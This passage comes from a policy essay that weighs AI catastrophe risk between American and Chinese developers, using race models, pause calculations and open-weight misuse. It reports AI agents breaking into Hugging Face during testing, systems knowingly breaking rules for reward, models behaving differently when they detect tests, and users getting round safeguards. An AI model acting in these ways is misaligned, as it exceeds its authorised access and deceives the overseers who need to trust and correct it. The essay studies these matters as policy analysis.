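| Slows to 5% of compute on capability research, with 25% on safety | 41 | 11 | 31 | 86 |
| Slows to 0.85% on capability research, with 25% on safety | 67 | 4 | 64 | 67 |

In a full-speed race, the leader accounts for about five-sixths of the risk. Three-quarters of its hazard falls in the upper half of the capability scale, which it crosses in the last three months. The follower is only a little over a third of the way up the scale when the leader finishes, according to a numerical solution of Gan's equations. If the danger ends then, the follower never reaches the more dangerous upper half.

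When the leader spends more on safety without slowing down, the follower's contribution rises from 13 to 16 points, although the follower's programme has not changed. The leader now causes fewer catastrophes, so there are more cases in which the follower has time to cause one.

As the leader slows down, the follower's share of the remaining risk also grows. If the leader uses 5 per cent of its compute for capability research, it needs about 33 months to finish instead of 18, and the follower advances much further in that time. The total risk still falls by almost half, from 80 to 41 per cent, so the leader's caution is well worthwhile, but the follower's share rises from about a sixth to about three-quarters. If the leader uses only 0.85 per cent, the follower catches up just as the leader finishes, and nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the follower.

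The second premise therefore conflicts with the third, which is that a lead leaves room for caution and that outside effort can get the leader to use it. If that effort succeeded, the danger would no longer come mainly from American developers. Someone who multiplies the probabilities of the four premises as if they were independent misses this conflict. The conflict is a reason to review the division of effort as American practice changes. The early work in the United States would still not have been a mistake, since it would have reduced the American share of the danger.

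A country's share of the risk also differs from the amount that people could remove by working on that country. In the model, the follower accounts for 13 points of the 80 per cent total risk. Removing its programme entirely would lower the total by only 5 points, to 75 per cent, because in most of the cases where the follower causes the catastrophe first, a leader racing at full speed would have caused one later.

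### If the first arrival does not end the danger

Gan explicitly assumes that the danger ends at the first arrival, and the totals depend heavily on this assumption. If both programmes run to completion, a full-speed race carries a 99 per cent risk, and slowing to 5 per cent reduces the total only to 86 per cent.

A reader who is unsure whether the first arrival ends the danger can average the two cases. At even odds, the risk is about 90 per cent in a race and 64 per cent with the slower leader. If the danger continues after the first arrival, the risk is higher than if it ends there, by 19 points in a race and 45 points when the leader slows. Whether the danger continues therefore matters more to people who expect American developers to be careful than to people who expect them to race.

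When both programmes run to completion, the leader can do little on its own, and large reductions in the total require both a pause by the leader and more safety learning by the follower. If the leader takes the longest pause it can without losing its lead, which is 12 months in the model, and spends the time on safety, the total is still 94 per cent. With that pause, the total would fall to 62 per cent if the follower gained safety knowledge as fast as the leader normally does, or to 47 per cent if the follower kept its slower rate but also adopted half of what the leader learned. Without the pause, either improvement would leave the total at 94 per cent, because two racing countries have little time to learn anything.

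None of these percentages is an estimate of the real risk. *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project's set of proposals for American regulation, is the source of the 18 months and the 75 per cent. It offers them "for the sake of example" and stresses its authors' uncertainty. Gan also tries a much lower risk from the leader alone, 25 per cent, which gives a full-speed race a total risk of 28 per cent. The assumption that the follower learns about safety half as fast is also a judgment, and evidence on Chinese developers' safety practice could raise or lower that rate.

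The model also leaves out third countries and treats the follower's programme as fixed. Beijing might respond to American caution by becoming more cautious too, or it might speed up because it saw a chance to win. The direction of the main result is more reliable than its size, because if the leader becomes safer and the follower carries on as before, the follower's share of the danger has to rise.

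### What the incidents of 2026 show

Events in 2026 support the view that new dangers appear first in the leading country. AI agents from American developers accessed outside computer systems without authorisation. In the best documented case, in July, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, both published reports on the incident. Rendall and colleagues cite those reports as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, the training signal developers use to represent what they want.

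A break-in of this kind requires an agent that can find and exploit weaknesses over many steps without direction. The most capable models do this best, so it is unsurprising that American agents were involved. Rendall and colleagues mention another problem at the frontier, where the best systems can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently as a result. People who study such failures in the newest models will learn about them earlier if they work with American developers.

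The incidents are much weaker evidence about where most of the danger will come from. With a US lead of six to ten months, Chinese agents would become able to carry out a similar break-in between about January and May 2027. A year with American incidents and no known Chinese ones is therefore to be expected, whether or not Chinese systems later prove equally dangerous. American companies also have far more compute, so they can run more agents and more tests, each of which could go wrong. The incidents also fell far short of a catastrophe, and a country that has the most small accidents won't necessarily have the largest one.

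There may also have been Chinese incidents that nobody outside China heard about. In the Hugging Face case, the victim went public before OpenAI had worked out that its agents were probably responsible. A foreign company attacked by a Chinese agent could also go public, but linking the attack to a particular developer might require records that only the developer has. If the victim were also Chinese, foreigners would depend on Chinese companies or officials to tell them about the attack.

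Chinese developers have strong reasons to keep quiet about problems with their models. Sihao Huang, then a policy fellow at the research organisation RAND, told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that Chinese companies had gone out of business because a product's output offended the Communist Party. He was describing political censorship, not safety failures, but a company that fears closure has a motive to hide any embarrassing behaviour by its models. Fear of the regulator could also make a company report an accident promptly to the government without telling the public.

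Legal duties to report incidents do not guarantee publication either. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that companies providing the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, though the scope of this duty is legally uncertain. The United States and China agreed in November on a direct channel for serious incidents. One government could use it to warn the other, and neither would have to publish the warning.

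Outsiders would probably hear of a smaller proportion of Chinese incidents than of American ones. If they heard of 30 per cent, for example, and two comparable incidents had happened in China in 2026, there would be a 49 per cent chance that they had heard of neither. So the lack of public reports is only slight evidence that Chinese agents have behaved better.

### Misuse and open-weight models

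Being first matters less for misuse. Suppose that above a certain level of capability, a model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. That level stays the same as the frontier advances. If an American model reaches it first and a Chinese model reaches it some months later, an attacker can then use whichever is easier to get, even if American developers have built something better by then.

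Who can use each model, and on what terms, matters more than which country built it. A company that keeps its model closed can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious customers and repair safeguards that fail. It can do none of this once it publishes the parameters. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that nobody controls access to open models and that their safeguards are easy to bypass.

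Whether a model is kept closed, and how good its safeguards are, can matter much more than the size of a country's lead, as an invented example shows. Suppose an American company builds a dangerous model and keeps it closed, with safeguards that stop 95 per cent of harmful requests. Six months later, a Chinese company publishes an equally dangerous model with no effective safeguards. In the five years after the American model's release, attackers get the equivalent of three months of unrestricted access from it (5 per cent of 60 months) and 54 months from the Chinese model. Doubling the American lead to 12 months would reduce the 54 months to 48, while keeping the Chinese model closed with equally good safeguards would reduce them to less than three.

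The developer's nationality is incidental here. If an American company published the parameters of a frontier model, the dangerous capability would be available everywhere at once, without even the six-month delay. But the companies that publish strong models are mostly Chinese, and NDTV reported in July that Alibaba planned to publish its Qwen3.8 Max as well.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading American models and could not complete the hardest stages of ExploitBench, a test of browser attacks, but it was the best open-weight model so far. It also helped build attacks without refusing. A criminal would therefore find Kimi K3 easier to use for any attack within its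 ability, but would still need an American model, and a way past its safeguards, for the most difficult attacks.

An American company that restricts access to a dangerous model may therefore gain only a few months. Andrew Strait, a senior official at AISI, warned in June that open models could soon have cyber abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Mythos (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the gap on cyber tasks had narrowed since 2025.

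Those months help defenders more in cyber security than in biology. A software company can use the best American model to find and repair flaws before attackers can exploit them with an open model, so the danger in cyber security depends partly on the gap between attackers' and defenders' tools. A shorter gap leaves defenders less time, which is AISI's concern. Biology has no comparably quick repair, and developing and distributing a vaccine or better protective equipment can take much longer than six months. A fixed threshold therefore describes the danger from biological weapons better than the danger from cyberattacks.

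The follower's share of misuse may be lower than the invented example implies, for two reasons. First, closed models are less secure than the 95 per cent figure assumes if attackers find reliable ways round their safeguards, and Rendall and colleagues point to extensive evidence that clever users can manipulate frontier systems. Second, Chinese companies may publish less in future, as Anthropic suspects they already do, although Alibaba's plan for Qwen3.8 Max suggests otherwise. If the strongest Chinese models became closed and well protected, most of the extra danger from the follower would disappear.

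### Dangerous tools that need little compute

In 2024 Huang told 80,000 Hours that China was one and a half to two years behind in language models, but he gave a further reason to worry about it despite that lag. He argued that some of the most dangerous systems need far less compute than a frontier model. His main example was biological research software such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Even the largest of these tools needed orders of magnitude less compute than the leading language models, so China already had enough to train them. He thought the same might be true of a system built only for cyberattacks, which would not need a language model's general reasoning or mathematics and could learn from much less data.

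He also expected Chinese users to get frontier capabilities without building frontier models, either by stealing models or by using ones that American companies gave away. At the time, Meta seemed likely to publish versions of its Llama model as capable as GPT-4.

Two years later, China matters for misuse, as Huang expected, but partly for different reasons. He expected capabilities to flow from American companies to Chinese users, but they also flow from Chinese companies to everyone else, because the open models that worry British officials are now Chinese. In cyber security, the open systems causing concern are large general-purpose models rather than the small specialised agents he described. General models have proved useful for hacking partly because hacking involves a lot of ordinary programming.

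General models have also become much more useful in biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that they outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems that arise in experiments. These abilities could help someone carry out a plan, while a specialised tool could help them design something new, such as a protein. A person with both kinds of help might be more dangerous than a person with only one.

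Huang's point about compute still applies to such design tools. If a tool needs a hundredth of the compute of a frontier model, limits on the chips that Chinese companies can buy will not prevent them from building it, and the US lead in general-purpose AI is weak evidence of who will build it first. A university in a third country might be able to build it. For this part of the risk, people who concentrate on either the United States or China could miss the source of the danger. They might do better to work on controlling the supply of dangerous biological materials or on defences against disease.

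### War and the seizure of power

War is harder to assign to one country's AI systems, because it would come from the rivalry between countries. States have sometimes attacked a rival to stop it gaining a decisive advantage. If American AI began to improve itself rapidly, China might attack the data centres. Huang told 80,000 Hours that a Chinese leader might conclude that the United States was about to dominate the rest of history and decide to launch a nuclear attack first. American systems would in one sense have caused the war, although the Chinese government would have chosen to attack.

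Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt this would happen. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they add that the United States was willing to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and that a visible surge in a rival's AI would make an attack more likely. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, gives the two countries another reason to fight.

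The country that is behind may also take risks because it is behind. Rendall and colleagues suggest that weaker states losing ground might want to automate decisions about launching nuclear weapons, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Such a state could give the decision to an AI system well behind the frontier, whose mistakes could start a war. A longer American lead might increase this danger while reducing others. The agreement between Trump and Xi to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI applies to both governments, so work in only one capital could not secure it.

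A seizure of power differs because the group attempting it must have AI systems that its opponents cannot match. To dominate the world, it would need to be ahead of every other country, so for now it would most likely be in the United States. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to win partly to prevent permanent totalitarian rule, but Rendall and colleagues object that an American monopoly could also empower dictators at home.

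To control its own country, a government needs an advantage only over its own people. Huang described research by the economist Martin Beraja, who found that Chinese police bought more AI surveillance systems after unrest and that protests then became less likely. Rulers normally have to keep police officers and officials loyal, and Huang fears that automation will let rulers depend on fewer people. The surveillance systems in Beraja's research were not frontier language models, so the Chinese government could tighten its hold at home without catching up with American developers. An attempt to take over the United States would more likely involve frontier systems, because the officials and executives best placed to try it would have access to them first.

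## Whether a lead gives the United States room to be careful

A developer that is well ahead can hold a model back for testing and still release it first. The third premise of the case for concentrating on the leader is that the United States has this room and that outside effort can get the country to use it.

### How a lead makes caution affordable

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of the trade-off between speed and safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety *s*, its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

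Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, called enmity, measures how much it minds losing. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities and that the best team leads the second by Δ. The second team's options limit how careful the leader can be:

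1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ.
2. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff from winning this way.
3. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).
4. It therefore holds back as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which means that *s* can be no higher than Δ/*e*.

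The winner's safety is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 1 equals the speed a team would gain by abandoning every precaution. If enmity is 1, a team with a small lead of 0.1 chooses safety of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 per cent. With a large lead of 0.6, the chance falls to 40 per cent. If enmity is 0.5, the chance is 80 per cent with the small lead and zero with the large one.

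The model gives all teams the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the second team's. How careful American developers can be therefore depends on how much Beijing would mind an American victory. A policy that lengthens the US lead could leave safety unchanged if it also made China more afraid of losing. For example, if chip controls raised the lead from 0.4 to 0.5 and enmity from 0.6 to 0.75, the leader's safety would stay at two-thirds.

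Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge of capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The risk is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if both capabilities are public. A team that knows a rival is close behind knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race. But public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking.

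The United States and China are nearer to the public case, since researchers test new models soon after release, although these tests don't cover unreleased models. The model of the race is also very simple. Each team decides once and the losing team never builds anything, so the model leaves out the danger from systems a follower builds later.

### What people do when they are behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 participants recruited online, who played a race of this kind in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round both players chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more in that round, whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and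 each round after that had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

The player who had gone further won 100 units, far more than anyone could earn in a single round. But a winner who had chosen the unsafe option might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen that option, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment.

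Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but they found no significant difference. Their other prediction, that people who like risk would choose the unsafe option more often, also failed. They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. In a level race, a player who had just played safe had 80 to 90 per cent higher odds of choosing the unsafe option if the opponent had just chosen it.

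Players who were behind also chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead, but this result is less certain. After a round in which both had played safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That estimate was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen the unsafe option while their opponent played safe, a lead slightly raised the odds of choosing it again. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that none of these patterns shows cause and effect.

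Also, a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who took the risks, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. Volunteers playing for small sums are weak evidence about governments. Still, if the pattern holds for countries, a longer American lead would make American developers somewhat more careful and Chinese developers less careful. Imitation could help the leader, because players tended to play safe when their opponents did.

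### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Neither the model nor the experiment measures a lead in months, which a government would need to know before ordering a pause. If China is six months behind, the United States may be able to pause for more than six months before China catches up. In Gan's two-country model, part of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, meaning the methods and knowledge it picks up from the leader. That part slows as the follower gets closer, because it has less left to copy.

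Let *G* be the capability gap, with *G*₀ its size when the leader halts. Let *a* be the progress that the follower makes each month through its own research, and δ the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If both are constant, the catch-up time follows in four steps:

1. After the halt, the gap shrinks by *a* + δ*G* each month. The first part stays the same, while the second falls as the gap closes.
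2. After *t* months the gap is (*G*₀ + *a*/δ)e^(−δ*t*) − *a*/δ. It reaches zero at *T* = ln(1 + *u*)/δ, where *u* = δ*G*₀/*a* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt.
3. Before the halt, the follower was keeping pace by advancing *a* + δ*G*₀ each month. The lead in months was therefore *L* = *G*₀/(*a* + δ*G*₀).
4. Dividing the catch-up time by the lead gives *T*/*L* = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u*.

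This ratio is 1 when there is no diffusion and rises as diffusion becomes more important. For a lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12, the ratio is 2, which requires *u* to be about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies 80 per cent of the follower's progress at the moment of the halt and closes about 13 per cent of the gap each month. The follower slows down sharply as it approaches:

| Months since the leader halted | Share of the original gap remaining |
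|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 6 | 31% |
| 9 | 12% |
| 12 | 0% |

The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption. The AI Futures Project proposed it as plausible, and Gan worked out how much diffusion it implies. A follower that relied less on diffusion would catch up sooner. In Gan's full version of the model, in which compute keeps growing, a follower that gets 81 per cent of its progress from diffusion needs 12 months. With 41 per cent it needs 7.6 months, and with none it needs six. How long the United States could stop therefore depends on how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation, which is disputed.

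ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American developers closely. This supports the view that China gains a great deal by coming second, although it doesn't measure how long China takes to catch up. ChinaTalk's definition of following includes distillation, but also reusing efficiency gains that American companies have already proved, buying similar training data more cheaply, and reading what American researchers publish.

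A leader can also slow down without stopping, and it stays ahead if it moves at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone. In the example above, the follower's own research supplies a fifth of its pace, so the leader could slow to a fifth of its usual speed and stay ahead indefinitely. At half speed, the gap would shrink and level off at 37 per cent of its original size. If the leader then halted, the follower would still need almost seven months to catch up.

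### Pauses that help and slowdowns that backfire

In Gan's model, the leader can pause for at most 12 months and stay in front. A pause of that length cuts the global risk of catastrophe from 80 per cent in a full-speed race to 29 per cent if the leader stops capability research at the outset and moves the freed compute into safety research. If the leader instead spends the year serving customers and does no safety research, the risk falls only to 71 per cent.

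These figures depend on two assumptions. The first is that the danger ends everywhere once one country finishes. If it doesn't, most of the benefit disappears, as the previous section explained. The second is that the leader needs only 18 months at full speed. If it needs 36 months, the best pause starts in about the fifteenth month and leaves a risk of 49 per cent, compared with 87 per cent in a race. A 12-month pause also uses up the whole lead, so if the American government had overestimated the catch-up time by two months, the United States would be behind when it restarted.

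Two kinds of slowdown raise the global risk in the model. A monthly risk ceiling slows the leader just enough to keep its current danger below a fixed level. A lag forces the leader to do its research with an AI model from some months earlier. Without the follower, the ceiling would lower the risk from the leader's own programme from 75 to 65 per cent, and the lag would lower it to 68 per cent. With the follower racing, the ceiling raises the global risk from 80 to 97 per cent, and the lag raises it to 87 per cent.

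Both rules fail because they delay the leader late in the transition, when its systems are already highly capable. The follower then has time to catch up, and two very dangerous programmes run at once. An equally long delay near the beginning would come while the leader's systems are less dangerous, and its safety research would protect everything it built afterwards. So the timing of a slowdown can matter as much as its length, at least while China is racing.

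The United States could also gain time by making itself harder to copy. Halving the rate of diffusion raises the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9 and the longest safe pause to 15.2 months. With that longer pause, the risk falls from 29 per cent to 18. About four points of that reduction come from the follower's slower progress and seven from the longer pause. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which roughly represents tighter chip controls, lowers the risk to 24 per cent. Gan does not estimate what either measure would cost, so these results don't show which is the better use of money.

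Some safety researchers would consider a year a short time. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research sorted plans for preventing an AI takeover by how much time each would have. Plan A has about ten years, because governments have made a strong international agreement. Plan B has one to three years, because the US government treats the lead as a national security priority. In Plan C, a leading company uses most of its two-to-nine-month lead for safety work. In Plan D, the company won't use much of its lead this way, and perhaps 10 to 30 concerned employees do the work.

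A 12-month national pause would be at the low end of the range for Plan B, and it would need the US government's support. Without that support, the time available is one company's lead over its competitors, most of which are also American.

### Competition among American companies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He put their usual lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months. Anthropic had just delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called a "very substantial" delay. Google had released four models in its Gemini 4 series between the middle of October and 18 November. A competitor may therefore pass a company that stops for six weeks, even if every Chinese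 developer is still half a year behind.

Extra competitors also increase the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In the example with public capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 42 per cent with two teams to 67 per cent with five. With more teams, the best two are likely to be closer together, so the leader can take fewer precautions without being overtaken.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled this competition with three companies in one country and no foreign rival. Each company gains by finishing early, because an early finish improves its chance of winning the market. A catastrophe caused by any of them ruins all three. Gan asks how much risk one more month of delay must remove before a company will accept it, and calls this amount the hurdle. With *N* companies, the hurdle is

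*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, the rate at which any reward loses value with each month of delay. The winner's prize is a share π of the industry's value, and κ measures how strongly finishing earlier improves a company's odds of winning. Gan uses three companies, a discount rate of 0.25 per cent, a κ of 0.075 and a prize worth half the industry's value. At that κ, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5.

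The first term, 0.75 per cent, is three times the discount rate because one company's delay makes only a third of the industry safer, while the company bears the full loss from waiting. The second term, 7.5 per cent, is what the company loses by giving competitors a better chance at the prize. A racing company therefore rejects another month of delay unless a month's delay by the whole industry would lower the cumulative hazard by at least 8.25 percentage points. If a common rule slows all three companies equally, no company falls behind the others, and the required reduction drops to 0.25 percentage points.

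| Case | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 18 | 75% |
| Four companies racing | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three companies, with speed no help in winning the prize | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 69 | 6% |

The 18 months are an input, since Gan chose κ to make the companies race at that speed. The model's result is that the same companies, with the same fear of catastrophe, would prefer to take 69 months if they could all be held to it. This preference is weaker if the danger is smaller, and the result also assumes that companies correctly weigh a catastrophe against their profits.

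China limits how much of this slowdown the United States could use. A rule that stretched development to 69 months would leave only 0.06 per cent of compute for capability research. In Gan's two-country model, the follower would overtake a leader that slow after about 13.6 months. If the leader must stay in front and keeps its usual safety effort, the best fixed share for capability research is 2.5 per cent, and the global risk is 57 per cent. So competition between companies wastes time that the national lead provides, but a domestic rule can achieve only part of the slowdown the companies would choose if China did not exist.

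Restraint by a single company achieves much less than a common rule, because the others slow down only partly. If all of them promised to go slowly, the promise would not hold, because each would gain by breaking it. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan expects the companies to keep racing as fast as before. In the model, even a rule that made every company devote 25 per cent of its compute to safety, up from 5 per cent, would lower the risk only from 75 to about 54 per cent, because the companies would respond to safer systems by racing harder.

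Gan also finds that companies would slow down without any rule if each published its capability research immediately, because none could then get ahead. But publishing would also give that research to Chinese developers. Measures that reduce racing among US companies can therefore shorten the national lead, so people working on either problem have to consider the other.

### What safety rules cost the lead

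David Sacks's view that every month counts rests on the assumption that rules cause months of delay. The writer Scott Alexander argued in 2025 that the safety rules then under discussion would set the United States back by only 1 to 2 per cent of the race, which is between five and 11 days if the race lasts 18 months. In Gan's model, the delay would be three or four days if the rules took 2 per cent of research compute instead of 2 per cent of the time. The delay is shorter because research speed rises much less than in proportion to compute. A company that halved its research compute would finish in 22.1 months instead of 18.

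Rohit Krishnan, an essayist who writes about technology and economics, replied that the direct cost of compliance is a poor measure of how much regulation slows an industry. A company may drop a project because it can't predict what a regulator will decide, and a modest law may grow stricter over time. These effects are real and hard to measure, but they would have to be very large to eliminate the United States' lead. A six-month delay in an 18-month race would make it a third longer, which is about 17 to 33 times Alexander's estimate.

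Rules that require companies to publish safety plans or pay for outside tests are unlikely to delay them that much. Alexander's figure is of little use for judging rules meant to slow development, because delay is their purpose. Krishnan's warning about rules that grow is more relevant to these, since a limit on speed could easily outlast the reasons for it.

ChinaTalk distinguishes two ways of slowing down. If the United States limited companies' compute or their use of AI to automate research, it would lose much of its lead, but probably not all of it. If companies instead kept building at the same speed but released finished models later, China would have fewer new models to learn from. Suppose Chinese developers gain six months of progress by following American releases. Delaying those releases by six months would then deprive them of about six months of material, and the gap might not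 change much.

Delayed releases protect the lead better, but they do less about loss of control. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before release came up. Keeping a model from customers gives its developer time to find such behaviour, but the developer's own staff and systems remain exposed to it.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that measuring the lead in months understates the American advantage. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and as AI improves, compute yields more research and more work from AI systems. On this view, the United States could let its lead in models shrink for a while and still be able to pull ahead again. Parrack considers several ways this could go wrong: China could pool its compute while American companies kept theirs apart, export controls could fail, or the United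 States could lose its lead by accident. Gan's results support the concern about export controls, since a follower six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months rather than 12 if it had as much compute as the leader.

Today's lead therefore seems large enough to allow a domestic testing or disclosure rule, even if the burden is several times what Alexander estimated. It may also be large enough to allow a slowdown of up to a year, but that depends on whether China relies on following the United States and whether chip controls continue to work.

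### Whether the United States would use the time

The most prominent proposal to use some of the lead for safety came from inside the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. He thought this would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of that time. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet.

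The essay does not call for a halt. Amodei proposes three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because the law makes it difficult for competitors to coordinate.
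3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The second step resembles the common rule in Gan's model of companies, and the outside evaluators would help enforce it. Amodei believes that coordination could provide more time without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. He thinks even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

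Anthropic also wants to make the lead longer. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei supports restrictions on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against model theft, and action against distillation. The argument is that a longer lead gives a country more room to slow down. Gan's results on diffusion also indicate that such measures lengthen the possible pause. In its policy paper on competition with China, Anthropic hoped for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, about the same as the year or two that Amodei wants to spend.

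Under this plan, nothing obliges the United States to spend the extra months on safety. Pursuing a longer lead just to win could make China more hostile and leave American developers racing each other as fast as before. The case for extending the lead is much stronger if there is also a rule on how to use the extra time.

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support for the September essay, and that Altman said OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. President Trump refused a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Gan's model predicts the companies' support, since each would prefer a slower race if the others slowed down as well. Their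 support is weaker evidence that any of them would slow down alone.

Anthropic has since gone somewhat further on its own. Besides delaying the training of its next model, it paused general releases of new frontier models. It also keeps any model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days after training, except for safety work. Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, set out principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that these principles include government power to block unsafe models, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build its successor, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing further.

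Two of these proposals resemble the rules that backfire in Gan's two-country model. A waiting period makes companies do research with older models, as the lag does. A safety threshold could act like a risk ceiling by causing the longest delays when models are most capable. The comparison is loose because the effect depends on how long the delay is and whether companies use it for safety research. Congress could reduce the risk of backfiring by requiring more delay early, while the lead is intact, and by making the rules easier to relax if China came close to catching up.

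Some safety researchers think the plan is too modest. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, for the AI Futures Project, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if China insisted on racing, and then as slowly as possible without losing to it. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

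They disagree mainly about how long it takes to learn to build such systems safely. If one or two years is enough, the US lead could provide much of that time. If it takes ten, the lead is useful mainly as time to negotiate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland's longer estimate is also a judgment, and nobody has yet built the systems needed to settle the question.

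The evidence is better for the first half of the third premise than for the second. An estimate of 85 per cent seems reasonable for the chance that the lead allows at least several months of caution. The chance that outside effort gets the United States to use most of that time is perhaps 50 per cent, given that leading companies have asked for a common rule and the president has refused one. Multiplying the two puts the premise at about 43 per cent, roughly half of the 80 per cent assumed at the start. If the other three premises stay at 80 per cent and are independent, the chance that the whole argument holds falls from 41 to 22 per cent. A law that slowed all American frontier companies together would be the best reason to raise the estimate for this premise again.

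## How work in one country changes what happens in the other

Work to reduce AI risk from either the United States or China can also change the risk from the other. This spillover makes it harder to decide how to divide effort between them. Safety methods, capabilities and political arguments pass between the two countries, and some agreements are worth little unless both governments keep them. Someone working in Washington may therefore already be reducing the danger from Chinese systems, or adding to it.

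### How safety ideas reach China

In February 2025 a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they describe as China's version of the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces it to a few Chinese scientists who worried about advanced AI in the late 2010s. Their concerns gained political standing in 2023, when prominent Chinese figures attended the British government's summit at Bletchley Park and signed an American nonprofit's statement on the risk of human extinction. After Britain and the United States set up their institutes, Chinese experts with contacts abroad and in government built a counterpart.

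This did not require a treaty. The experts included Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award for computer science; and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. A few foreign meetings and publications therefore involved people who could brief the Chinese leadership. Singer and colleagues think a speech by Xi may show their influence.

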